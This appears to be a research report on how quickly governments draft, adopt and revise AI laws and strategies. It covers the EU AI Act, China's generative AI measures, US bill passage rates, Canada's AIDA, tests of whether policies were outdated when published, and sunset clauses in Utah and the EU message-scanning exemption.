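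The average also covers only laws that passed. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals during the term. A 2016 proposal on social security coordination was still unfinished when the term ended, after national governments had rejected two provisional deals. EU proposals can carry over after an election, so an old one may still pass and raise the average, as a directive on women on company boards did after ten years of deadlock in the Council.

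### China's interim measures

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI services. It accepted comments until 10 May. The final measures are dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August, four months after the draft. The joint publication in July is a better adoption date than 23 May, when a meeting of the agency approved the text, because six other government bodies also had to agree. Counting only to 23 May would cut the drafting time to six weeks.

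China got there faster partly by leaving out steps that the EU procedure includes.

| | EU AI Act | China's interim measures |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | New statute | Departmental rules under existing laws |
| Who had to agree | Parliament and a qualified majority of 27 governments | Seven central government bodies |
| Vote in a legislature | Yes | No |
| Public comment | White paper consultation, then feedback on the proposal | One month on the draft |
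| Published impact assessment | Yes | None |
| Notice before the first rules applied | Eight months from adoption | Five weeks |

Nobody outside the government could block the measures, but objections raised during the month of comments changed them. The draft made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, which they could hardly guarantee for text collected from the internet. The final version instead asked them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. It also exempted organisations that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the public in China.

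The measures also cover much less than the AI Act. They deal with generative AI services for the public, while the EU was building a general system for AI in hiring, medical devices, policing and many other areas, with new supervisory bodies to enforce it. The measures rely on laws about cybersecurity, data security and personal information that China had already passed, and the four months exclude the years spent on those laws.

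A general Chinese AI law would be a closer match for the AI Act. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that China announced such a law on its legislative agenda in 2023. Two years later, the government had not sent a draft to the legislature. China regulated one product very quickly through an agency but has moved more slowly on a statute, which suggests that much of the difference in speed between China and the EU comes from the type of legal instrument.

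### Most AI bills never become law

A table of well-known laws is a poor guide to what happens to a typical bill. Ten of the twelve entries in the sample passed, while in counts of American bills, between 2% and 16% did.

The lowest rate comes from research on the US Congress. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, found that 4.23% of US AI bills introduced from 2017 to 2025 reached "any terminal outcome". The same figure appears in *From Proposals to Enactment*, a paper for another machine learning conference, NeurIPS, in 2025. A poster by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin explains how the researchers obtained it. They collected 150 federal bills from the official site Congress.gov, running to August 2025, and sorted them by where they ended up. Their measure, which they call the action rate, is

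action rate = (bills passed + bills declined) / bills proposed

The 4.23% of bills counted as terminal includes those that legislators voted down but not those that expired when a Congress ended, even though expired bills can no longer become law either. The figure is therefore neither the share of bills that became law nor the share whose fate was settled.

The poster's own breakdown also gives a different result from 4.23%. Of the 150 bills, three passed and one was declined, which together make 2.7%. No whole number of bills out of 150 gives 4.23%, so that figure may come from a slightly different version of the data. Another 89 bills had stalled in committee, 26 had seen no action after introduction, 14 had expired and 13 were waiting on a calendar, which leaves four unaccounted for. The enactment rate is more useful here, and it is 2%, because only three bills passed, none of them about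 AI safety.

That 2% could also be too low. Bills from 2025 still had more than a year to pass when the data ended, and Congress also puts AI provisions into larger laws, which a count of separate AI bills can miss. But the 150 bills are only part of the total. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) found 240 federal bills about AI or automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 alone, after leaving out budget bills and those that mentioned AI only in passing. It is unclear whether the missing bills passed at a higher rate.

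The NeurIPS researchers also found that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, and suggested that broad coalitions lead to more debate. The evidence is weak, because the p-value was 0.027 in a model with twelve variables. If that figure is uncorrected for multiple tests, it misses the corrected threshold of about 0.004. Bills with more sponsors may also be more ambitious, and so harder to pass for other reasons.

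State legislatures pass a larger share.

| Bills counted | Number | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI bills, 2017 to August 2025 (Khan and colleagues) | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| State AI bills, 2023 (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*) | 191 | 14 | 7% |
| State AI bills, as of July 2026 (GW Regulatory Studies Center) | Nearly 1,200 | 150 | About 13% |
| Texts on labelling AI content, 2022 to January 2025 (Fábrega and colleagues) | 43 | 7 | 16% |

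The third row comes from the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The rows overlap and define an AI bill differently, so they do not show a trend. Khan, Akengin and colleagues make a more consistent comparison in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, which follows 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026. They found that states enacted AI laws at eight times the federal rate. The main obstacle to a floor vote was referral to a specialist committee. After that stage, agreement between the parties mattered most.

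The last row covers one policy over its whole run. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) searched for American and EU legislation on watermarks, labels and other ways to identify AI-generated content. They found 43 texts, of which seven had become law and 36 had failed. Their search period ended when a Congress did, and unfinished federal bills expire at that point. They call the failed texts "rejected", but legislators may have run out of time on some bills rather than decided against them.

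The legislature a bill starts in may predict whether it passes better than its text does. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the fate of 99 bills, 38 of which had passed. From the text alone, the models scored 0.80 on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for bills that passed and bills that failed. A rule that looked only at whether a bill was in the US Congress scored 0.86. The records of how the researchers chose the bills are incomplete, so the exact scores matter less than the models' failure to beat this rule.

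A bill that passes may not create new rules for AI companies, either. Pham and colleagues found that roughly 30% of the bills they collected focused on setting up task forces.

Expiry also distorts measurements of speed. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, found that several enacted federal measures had taken more than a year. The longest, a section on a research fellowship for flood forecasting with AI as one possible topic, took 664 days. A training programme on AI for government buyers took 445 days. A Congress lasts about 730 days, so a federal bill can hardly take longer than that and still pass. If it runs out of time, its sponsors have to introduce a new bill, and the count restarts. This is partly why American laws look quick beside European ones.

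### The death of Canada's AIDA

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) ran out of time before becoming law. The government introduced it on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's private-sector privacy law. AIDA would have placed duties on companies behind "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the definition of high impact to later regulations. The government did not consult the public on the text before introducing it.

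The House of Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and sent it to a committee. That autumn the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that set out seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose AI, so the committee had a substantially different bill to examine. It had not finished by 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced plans to resign and Parliament was prorogued. Prorogation ends a session and all unfinished government bills, so AIDA ended after 30 months.

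Even if AIDA had passed, it would not have applied soon, because the government expected to need about two years after passage to write the first regulations. Ministers introduced the bill sooner by skipping the consultation and postponing the main definition, but both caused problems in committee. Joining AIDA to the privacy reform also gave legislators more to disagree about. A simpler bill might have passed before the resignation ended this one.

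Thirty months was not unusually slow for a bill like Canada's AIDA. The EU still had no political agreement on its AI Act in October 2023, thirty months after the Act was proposed. But the EU proposal could have survived the 2024 European election if negotiators had missed their deadline, while the Canadian government would have had to start again. It chose not to revive AIDA, and its 2026 strategy planned no general AI law.

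### Adjusting for failed bills

The median can include bills that have not become law without an estimate of how long they would take, because they go at the slow end of the list. AIDA never passed, and Brazil's bill was still awaiting a lower-house vote at the end of 2025, 31 months after its introduction. Including both raises the median time to adoption from 4.5 months to 7, and the median time to application from 15 months to 20.

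Some of the enacted laws were also second attempts. South Korean legislators introduced an AI bill in July 2020, and it expired with several others when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Counting from that bill raises South Korea's drafting time from 6 months to 53. California's governor vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 raises the drafting time for SB 53 from 8 months to 19, although SB 53 was a narrower bill. With these earlier start dates, the median for all twelve laws is between 9 and 10 months.

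Even that figure describes only prominent bills. If fewer than half of all AI bills pass, as every American count suggests, there is no median time to adoption for all introduced bills, because most are never adopted.

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, have doubled every 7 months over the long run and every 4.2 months more recently. For the twelve laws in the sample, the 7 months from first draft to adoption cover one doubling at the long-run rate or 1.7 at the recent rate. The 20 months from first draft to application cover 2.9 doublings (a sevenfold increase) at the long-run rate or 4.8 (a 27-fold increase) at the recent rate. More than half of those doublings come after legislators have fixed the text.

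## How many AI strategies and laws were outdated when they were published?

Governments have adopted 21 of the 24 documents in the sample (11 strategies and 10 laws). None of the 21 clearly fails any of the three tests of whether a document was current when published. Eight pass all three, and the other 13 have at least one undetermined result. Nine documents would count as outdated under broader definitions.

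There seems to be no published count to compare this with, since most studies of AI strategies, like Faveri and Bhasin's, deal with content. Researchers at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, ran a computer analysis of 213 documents about the AI plans of 54 countries. Radu's *The second generation of national AI strategies* comes closer by examining how the updated plans of eight countries responded to developments in AI. But those updates date from 2020 to 2022, too early to show how governments responded to ChatGPT.

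### Searching the texts

A text search makes the omission test easier to repeat:

1. Search the adopted text, in its original language, for "generative", "foundation model", "general-purpose" and "agent".
2. Read each hit in context and discard those with another meaning.
3. If no hits remain, check whether a general definition covers the missing technology.
4. Count an omission only if large numbers of people or firms already used the technology on the publication date.

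Generative chatbots count as widely used from early 2023. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). Agents count as widely used from 2025, when tools that write and run code by themselves became common.

The second step matters because the search produces false hits. In the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), "general purpose" describes AI as a technology comparable to James Watt's steam engine, and later a type of computer chip. The strategy's long chapter on skills, research, data and computing never mentions generative AI or foundation models. The strategy still passes because ChatGPT came out 14 months after it was published.

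The search can also miss a document that covers the technology. Colorado's law doesn't define generative AI, but under certain conditions it exempts systems that answer questions in natural language, unless they help to make important decisions about people. This exemption is clearly meant for chatbots. The search works as intended on the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which estimates the economic value of generative AI and promises all post-secondary students access to "trusted AI agents". Some laws are specifically about generative AI, so they hardly need a search.

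### The results

| Document | Adopted | Omission | Overtaken figure | Early revision | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's strategy | January 2020 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Older than ChatGPT |
| Hungary's strategy | September 2020 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Older than ChatGPT; main targets run to 2030 |
| Brazil's strategy | April 2021 | Pass | Pass | Undetermined | Ministry replaced the annex in July 2021; reason unclear |
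| UK National AI Strategy | September 2021 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Older than ChatGPT |
| Singapore's second strategy | December 2023 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Discusses generative AI |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan | January 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Plans for the most advanced general models |
| Kenya's strategy | March 2025 | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Treatment of generative AI not established |
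| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Pass | Pass | Undetermined | Covers large language models; later changes not established |
| Pakistan's policy | July 2025 | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Treatment of generative AI not established |
| Japan's AI Basic Plan | December 2025 | Pass | Pass | Undetermined | Covers generative AI and agents; first year not over |
| Canada's *AI for All* | June 2026 | Pass | Pass | Undetermined | Covers generative AI and agents; first year not over |
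| Peru's Law 31814 | July 2023 | Undetermined | Pass | Pass | Two definitions of AI that point different ways |
| China's interim measures | July 2023 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Generative AI is their subject |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | March 2024 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Regulates generative AI; first amended just after a year |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | May 2024 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Covers any AI used in important decisions; postponed after 15 months |
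| EU AI Act | May 2024 | Pass | Undetermined | Pass | Has a chapter on general-purpose models; start dates relied on late standards |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | Pass | Pass | Undetermined | Defines generative AI; ministry promised a delay in fines |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | May 2025 | Pass | Pass | Undetermined | Broad definition of AI; later changes not established |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Pass | Pass | Undetermined | Regulates large foundation models; later changes not established |
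| Vietnam's AI law | December 2025 | Pass | Undetermined | Undetermined | Requires labels on AI-generated content; first year not over |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Pass | Pass | Undetermined | Regulates the largest models; amended under a political deal |

| Test | Pass | Fail | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| Overtaken figure | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| Early revision | 10 | 0 | 11 |
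| All three | 8 | 0 | 13 |

Peru's law is the hardest to classify because it is unclear whether it covers chatbots. It defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, wording it shares with a 2019 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Read narrowly, this excludes a chatbot that writes an essay. The OECD added "content" to its definition in November 2023, four months after Peru adopted the law. But Peru's law also describes AI as an emerging general-purpose technology, which is broad enough to include chatbots.

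The EU AI Act is hard to classify because the technical standards supporting its high-risk rules later fell behind schedule. The start dates for those rules would count as outdated when published only if the standards bodies had already admitted by May 2024 that they could not finish in time. It is unclear whether they had.

The test for early revision has the most undecided results. Four documents are less than a year old, so they could still be revised within their first year. Two others had changes in their first year that may not count as revisions. Brazil's ministry replaced the annex containing its strategy three months after approving the strategy, perhaps only to correct the text. South Korea's ministry promised companies a grace period of at least a year before any fines, which postponed the penalties but did not change the law.

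### Broader definitions of "outdated"

Each test has a rule that lets some documents through. Relaxing those rules gives a higher count.

| Change to the tests | Documents that would fail | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only documents that name generative AI or general-purpose models | Peru, Colorado, Japan's AI Promotion Act | 3 |
| Count any out-of-date figure, even one mentioned as background | UK 2021, Canada | 2 |
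| Count any change in the first 12 months, whatever the reason | Brazil, South Korea, New York | 3 |
| Count any change in the first 18 months, whatever the reason | The previous three, Utah, Colorado | 5 |
| All of these together | | 9 |

The first change is too strict for laws. Japan's act covers AI in general, and it would probably have become outdated sooner if it had named the products of 2025. For strategies, though, accepting a general definition makes the test very easy to pass. A strategy that promises more AI research technically covers every future kind of AI, even if the government never considered how that kind would affect schools or jobs.

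The two figures are more embarrassing than harmful. The Canadian strategy's target for business adoption of AI starts from "12% today", but that figure is for the year to mid-2025, and the strategy also reports that 14.5% of businesses planned to use AI by mid-2026. The target still makes sense from the higher starting point. The UK strategy cited a goal of spending 2.4% of GDP on research and development by 2027. Statisticians revised the figures in 2022 and found that the country had already passed 2.4% before the strategy was published. Neither ministers nor AI researchers could have known this in 2021, and the goal was not specific to AI.

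Changing the time limit has a larger effect. Utah amended its law about two weeks after the law's first year ended, and Colorado postponed its law three months after its first year ended. If two weeks can change the result, the result is weak evidence that a law was sound. But with a longer limit, the count also includes more changes unrelated to the state of AI on the day of adoption.

Another possible change is to drop the requirement of wide use. OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020. If that release counted, the strategies from Hungary, Brazil and the UK would have had to consider such models too. But governments would also have to guess which new products will matter, and most new products do not.

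### How the EU repaired its first draft

The AI Act passes the omission test only because the EU rewrote the April 2021 proposal, which regulated AI according to its intended purpose. A program sold for sorting job applications counted as high-risk, but the main duties did not apply to a general model with no declared purpose. The proposal did not define general-purpose AI, as Verfassungsblog pointed out. Colorado's law instead regulates a system according to what it does once somebody deploys it, so it covers a general chatbot that an employer uses to reject applicants.

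The Council, chaired by each EU country for six months at a time, was the first to address the gap.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No definition and no specific duties |
| November 2021 | Draft from Slovenia, as chair of the Council | A first article, which left most makers outside the Act |
| First half of 2022 | Draft from France, as chair | A definition based on functions such as translation and image recognition |
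| 6 December 2022 | Council's position | Keeps the definition and leaves the detailed duties to a later Commission act |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for the makers of foundation models |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those with systemic risk |

The Council started adding general-purpose AI to the AI Act a year before ChatGPT's release, so *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) is only partly right to attribute the addition to the surprise of large language models in late 2022. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) traces the definition in the Council's position to the French draft. The Council adopted that position six days after ChatGPT's release, unanimously according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), so the chatbot could hardly have influenced the text.

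ChatGPT's effect is easier to see in Parliament's version. The Council had defined general-purpose AI by what its provider "intended" it to do, while Parliament defined it by what people could use it for, including uses it wasn't specifically designed for. Parliament also introduced the term "foundation model" and gave the makers of these models their own duties, including documentation, testing and a summary of copyrighted training data.

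The EU nearly dropped the AI Act's duties for foundation models after adding them to the draft. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that companies regulate their foundation models through codes of conduct instead. The dispute took up much of the last weeks of negotiation. The compromise kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models with systemic risk, which the law identifies mainly through a compute threshold that has since started to work less well.

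The final definition of a general-purpose model should stay current longer than the threshold. The Act requires significant generality and competence at many distinct tasks, so a model trained in some new way can still qualify. The Act mentions a large amount of training data and self-supervised training (learning from raw data without human labels) only as an example of how developers might make such a model. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) presents these as two further conditions.

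The delay improved the AI Act. If the Act had taken the 20 months that EU laws take on average, the EU would have signed it in December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT came out and before Parliament had written the Act's duties for foundation models. It would have passed the omission test when it was signed, because few people had used ChatGPT yet, but it would have looked outdated by February 2023.

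This was partly luck, because ChatGPT was released while Parliament was still working on its position and could add a new set of duties. A similar product released in early 2024 would have come after the political agreement, when reopening the text so close to the June election could have meant losing the whole law.

### The repair that Canada never finished

Canada's AIDA went through a similar process but never became law. Its definition of an AI system included systems that "generate content", so the bill covered chatbots in principle five months before ChatGPT. It did little about them, though, because most of its duties depended on a "high-impact" category that was still undefined.

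The government first tried to fill the gap outside the bill, with a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023. In November it sent the committee the full text of its amendments. These would have required makers of general-purpose systems to assess and reduce risks before release and to make AI-generated output identifiable. They also listed the high-impact uses: employment, access to services, biometrics, content moderation, health care, courts and policing.

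Canada prepared its amendments 17 months after introducing its bill, while the European Parliament took almost 26 months to adopt its version. But the Canadian committee never voted on the amendments.

Brazil's Bill 2338 follows the same pattern and is also still outside the count. A commission of legal experts delivered the draft behind it in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. The version the Senate passed two years later included rules on general-purpose AI, generative AI, and payment for copyrighted works used in training. All three bills began with texts written before ChatGPT was widely used, and politicians later tried to add the missing technology. Nigeria's strategy is also excluded because it is unclear whether the government has approved it.

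### Strategies caught in the middle: Rwanda and Ghana

Rwanda's AI policy, which is outside the sample, was in preparation when ChatGPT appeared, unlike any strategy in the sample with known dates. *National AI Strategies & AI for Sustainable Development* (2020), a session page from the UN's Internet Governance Forum, says the government hired a think tank, The Future Society, to help develop the policy in 2020–2021. Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy* (2023) reports that the cabinet approved it on 20 April 2023. By then, ChatGPT had been available for less than five months and already had far more than 100 million users.

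*The National AI Policy* (2023), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, contains none of the four search terms in its published text, which includes a summary of a longer implementation plan. Even so, little in it was out of date. It plans more than 70 activities over five years, such as training teachers, buying cloud computing and sharing public data, and these remained useful after ChatGPT's release. It has no plan for how chatbots would change schoolwork or office work, although it promises new ethical guidelines every three years.

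Rwanda's policy passes the omission test if plans for AI in general count, but fails if a document must name the specific technology. If the policy dates from 2022, as the OECD's *AI Governance in Africa* lists it, it would pass regardless of its text, because ChatGPT was at most a month old then.

Ghana took the opposite approach and kept revising its strategy. Officials were reviewing draft recommendations in August 2022, according to The Future Society's *Cross-Ministerial Consultation Workshop for Ghana's National AI Strategy* (2022). The AI policy database AGORA dates a version for 2023–2033 to October 2023 in its entry *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023). The president launched the final strategy on 24 April 2026, according to the Ministry of Communication's *Ghana Launches National AI Strategy to Drive Digital Transformation and Economic Growth* (2026).

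The final text of the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) from Ghana's Ministry of Communication covers recent AI topics. It includes plans for GhanaChat, a large language model trained on government data, and a goal for a private Ghanaian laboratory to compete in building artificial general intelligence. But it also contains older material, and in Business Day Ghana's *Ghana's National AI Strategy Faces Questions Over Consistency, Governance Clarity* (2026), the security consultant Desmond Israel called parts of it a "mechanical revision". Some passages still gave 2033 as the end date, and the strategy cited consultations from 2022 without making clear whether officials had held new ones.

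The strategy also models its proposed AI authority partly on the UK's Office for AI, which the British government had absorbed into a ministry almost two years earlier. Searching a strategy for mentions of new technology does not reveal old evidence or institutions that no longer exist. Ghana's 2033 end date comes closest in the sample to failing the overtaken figure test.

### Do strategies age slowly anyway?

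One objection to counting outdated strategies is that strategies mostly deal with skills, funding and institutions, which change much more slowly than AI models, so even one that doesn't mention chatbots can remain a good plan.

Faveri and Bhasin's coding of 74 strategies supports the first part of this. Nearly all of them support research, 82% aim to build national capacity, and two-thirds mention skills as a route to their goals. Fewer than 30 (about 40% at most) focus on laws and regulation, where omitting a technology can leave a gap in somebody's duties. Capacity-building appears consistently in strategies from every year since 2017, although AI has gone through several generations in that time.

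The coding is limited as evidence because it records only whether a theme appears, so a sentence about research counts as much as a chapter. A theme can also last while its content goes out of date. The UK's 2021 strategy focused particularly on software engineers, data scientists and similar specialists, with 2,500 places on conversion courses. Canada's 2026 strategy puts more emphasis on ordinary users and promises free AI training to everyone. Both count as skills policy, but a government that still had only the UK's plan in 2026 would have missed most of the people who now use AI.

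The institutions that a strategy relies on can also disappear. The UK strategy relied on the Office for AI and on Tech Nation, a largely state-funded body that supported start-ups. Tech Nation lost its government grant and closed in 2023, and the Office for AI stopped being a separate body in 2024. Both changes resulted from political and budget decisions, so faster drafting would not have prevented them.

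Plans for computing power seem to go out of date fastest. In 2021 the UK promised a review of how much computing power it needed. Its January 2025 plan called for a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030. Faveri and Bhasin found the same shift more widely, with updated strategies giving more weight to computing, control over data, and safety. The objection therefore holds for most of what strategies contain, but not for some of the most expensive parts. Many strategies may pass the tests because they commit to little that could go out of date.

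### How much 21 documents can show

The sample consists of prominent documents chosen by hand, so the results do not give a failure rate for all AI policy. Even a random sample of this size would leave a wide range. If a share f of all documents were outdated, the chance of finding no failures among n documents would be

(1 − f)^n

All eight documents with a clear result on every test passed. If they were a random sample, there would be at least a 5% chance of this result even if up to about 31% of all AI policy documents were outdated on publication. Even that limit is unreliable because these documents are well known, and well-known strategies and laws tend to come from governments with more staff to revise a draft. Another reader might also classify the documents from Peru or South Korea differently.

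The timing of the documents matters more. ChatGPT was the largest change in widely used AI during these years, and four of the 21 documents came out before it. Work on most of the others began after its release, when no government could overlook it. Among the documents with known starting dates, only the EU AI Act and Peru's law were in progress when ChatGPT appeared and became law afterwards. The EU had time to update its text, but it is undetermined whether Peru's law was outdated when it was published.

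## Do sunset clauses make governments update AI policy?

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. There is only weak evidence that the deadline makes governments check whether a rule still works, as supporters expect. Deadlines usually put a law back on the agenda, but lawmakers often renew it without new evidence, and sometimes it expires because they can't agree on the details.

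### How expiry reverses the default

An ordinary law stays in force until the legislature votes to change it. A law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature votes to renew it, so its supporters have to find the votes and its opponents can win by delaying. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that this reverses the burden of proof, because a rule "must earn renewal with evidence". They think AI laws need such clauses because statutes are "sticky". Companies reorganise around a new law, and the people who work on compliance then have a reason to defend it.

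Reversing the default also creates a risk of losing a good law. Suppose that p is the chance that a law has become harmful by its expiry date, and that losing a good law does as much damage as keeping a bad one. Leaving aside the cost of renewal, a sunset clause is worthwhile if

p × x > (1 − p) × y

where x is the increase in the chance that legislators end or repair a bad law, and y is the chance that a good law lapses. If one law in five has become harmful, x has to be more than four times y. The clause therefore has to help legislators tell good laws from bad ones. If good and bad laws lapsed equally often, the clause would do more harm than good unless most laws had gone bad.

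The effect of inaction also depends on what expires.

| What expires | What happens if nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A whole law | All its rules end | The EU's exemption for message scanning |
| One provision | The rest of the law continues | Section 215 of the US Patriot Act, on access to business records |
| An agency | Its work stops, though duties on companies may continue | Licensing boards in Texas |
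| A delegated power | Existing rules stay, but the executive can't make new ones | The Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act, which renews itself unless Parliament or the Council objects |

### Few AI laws expire

Of the ten adopted laws in the sample, only Utah's appears to have an expiry date for the entire act. China called its generative AI measures "interim" but set no end date.

Elsewhere, expiry dates mostly apply to public bodies and programmes. The US Congress limited the National AI Initiative, which coordinates federal research, to ten years from January 2021. Texas created an AI advisory council in 2023 and scheduled it to close at the start of 2025. Such dates may save public money, but they don't update the rules that companies follow.

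In 2019, California passed a rare restriction with an expiry date. AB 1215 banned police from running facial recognition on body-camera footage for three years from January 2020. A bill to extend it failed in 2022, so the ban expired on schedule without being updated or replaced.

### Utah's AI Policy Act

Utah's act took effect on 1 May 2024 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, was originally due to expire on 7 May 2025. The act required people in licensed professions, such as accountants and nurses, to disclose when a customer was dealing with generative AI. It also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules while officials study them.

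Two bills in Utah's 2025 session moved the act's expiry date to 1 July 2027. One of them, SB 332, made no other change, according to its summary in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025). *Utah 2025 Regular Session* (2025), from the bill tracker LegiPlex, shows that legislators introduced SB 332 on 24 February and had a final text by 7 March. Eleven days isn't unusual in a 45-day session, but it left little time to examine how the act had worked.

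The other bill, SB 226, made substantive changes in the session when the act was due to expire. It limited the disclosure duty mainly to cases where a customer asks or the conversation is high-risk, such as one involving advice about health or money. The Utah Legislature also lists a safe harbour for companies that make certain disclosures, liability when AI is involved in breaches of consumer law, and new powers for the state's consumer protection division.

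It is less clear that the deadline caused the revisions. SB 332 shows that legislators could extend the act without revising anything. Colorado's AI law had no expiry date, yet the legislature reopened it within 15 months.

It is also unclear how much new evidence about AI went into SB 226. A third bill from the session, HB 452 on mental health chatbots, is a better example of learning, because the office had chosen mental health as the laboratory's first subject. The deadline may have encouraged the office to produce results quickly, but the evidence came from staff whose job was to study AI, and they could have done that under a permanent law.

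The remaining expiry date does not cover Utah's new disclosure rules. SB 226 put those rules in Chapter 75 of the state code's Title 13. The Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) lists Chapter 72, which contains the office and the laboratory, but not Chapter 75. Although the expiry clause was meant to keep rules current, if legislators do nothing, Utah will close the office that studies AI in July 2027 and keep the disclosure rules.

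The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) changed the office's duties and reorganised parts of the act, but kept the July 2027 end date. The changes took effect on 6 May 2026. The last regular session before the act expires begins in January 2027.

The extension also lengthened the time between compulsory votes from about 12 months to 26. At the recent rate of one doubling every 4.2 months, AI time horizons double about three times in 12 months and six times in 26. If a major new product appeared early in the longer period, the sunset clause would not make legislators respond until the period ended.

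### The EU's message-scanning exemption

The EU's exemption for scanning private messages has a longer history of renewals. Some companies were already voluntarily scanning messages for child sexual abuse material, but they lost their legal cover in December 2020, when a change in definitions brought messaging and webmail services under the EU's rules on confidential communications. In July 2021, the EU adopted a temporary exemption to last until it could agree on a permanent law.

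| Date | Event | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2021 | The EU adopts the exemption | 3 August 2024 |
| 29 April 2024 | The EU extends it | 3 April 2026 |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament rejects a second extension | None |
| 3 April 2026 | The exemption lapses | None |
| 23 July 2026 | The EU adopts a new version | 3 April 2028 |

*The Council gives the final green light to the prolongation* (Council of the EU, 2024) announced the first extension three months before the deadline. The Commission had proposed it on 30 November 2023, nearly three weeks before publishing its first report on how the exemption was working, although officials had presumably seen some of the data by then.

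The second evaluation, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), came out only 22 days before the second renewal proposal. Officials said the data were "insufficient" for a definitive answer on whether the scanning was proportionate. They saw no sign that it was disproportionate, and noted that governments had identified thousands of children. But many governments had sent their figures late or incomplete.

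The companies' error rates were also hard to compare. Google reported 0.54% for 2024, based on human checks of material its software had flagged. Meta reported 0.12%, but counted only decisions reversed after users appealed. The 2024 extension had introduced a standard reporting form to deal with such differences. Companies said it had arrived too late to use for their 2024 reports, and the EU still lacked basic evidence about its temporary law after four years and one renewal.

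The exemption then lapsed even though the European Parliament and national governments both wanted to extend it in some form. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* records that Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter and narrower extension, to August 2027. National governments wanted two more years without changes. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports that talks broke down on 16 March. Ten days later, members of Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament, and the exemption ended the following week.

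National governments sent a new text to Parliament in July, this time for a second reading, in which the governments' text passes unless an absolute majority of all members, then 360, votes to reject it. Members voted 314 to 276 for rejection, 46 votes short, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the scanning, notes in *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) that more than 100 members were absent. The exemption lapsed in the spring because its supporters disagreed about its scope, and it returned in the summer although most of the members who voted opposed it. The voting rules influenced both results more than any evidence about scanning did.

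Parliament made one important change, excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, such as those on WhatsApp and Signal. Bertuzzi and Genovese (2026), in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, report that privacy-minded members hoped the amendment would lead governments to reject the whole text. Instead, 25 governments accepted the text, one opposed it and one abstained.

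The Commission's report also described how offenders use generative AI to create abuse images, which makes it harder for police to identify real victims. But the amendments in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) dealt only with encryption, so the renewal changed the law without addressing the newest technical problem in the report.

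The revived exemption has applied since 31 July 2026. The Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022, and it was still under negotiation in August 2026. Each extension also gave negotiators more time to continue their disagreement. The EU might have taken just as long without the extensions, because the dispute over privacy is serious.

### What companies do when a law lapses

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat kept scanning after the April lapse, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. They did so openly for almost four months. *‘Irresponsible failure’*, an article republished by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, called the scanning illegal but said companies were still liable for removing illegal content on their platforms. Lawyers quoted in Tar's *Platforms face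 EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning* (2026) described the legal position as less clear.

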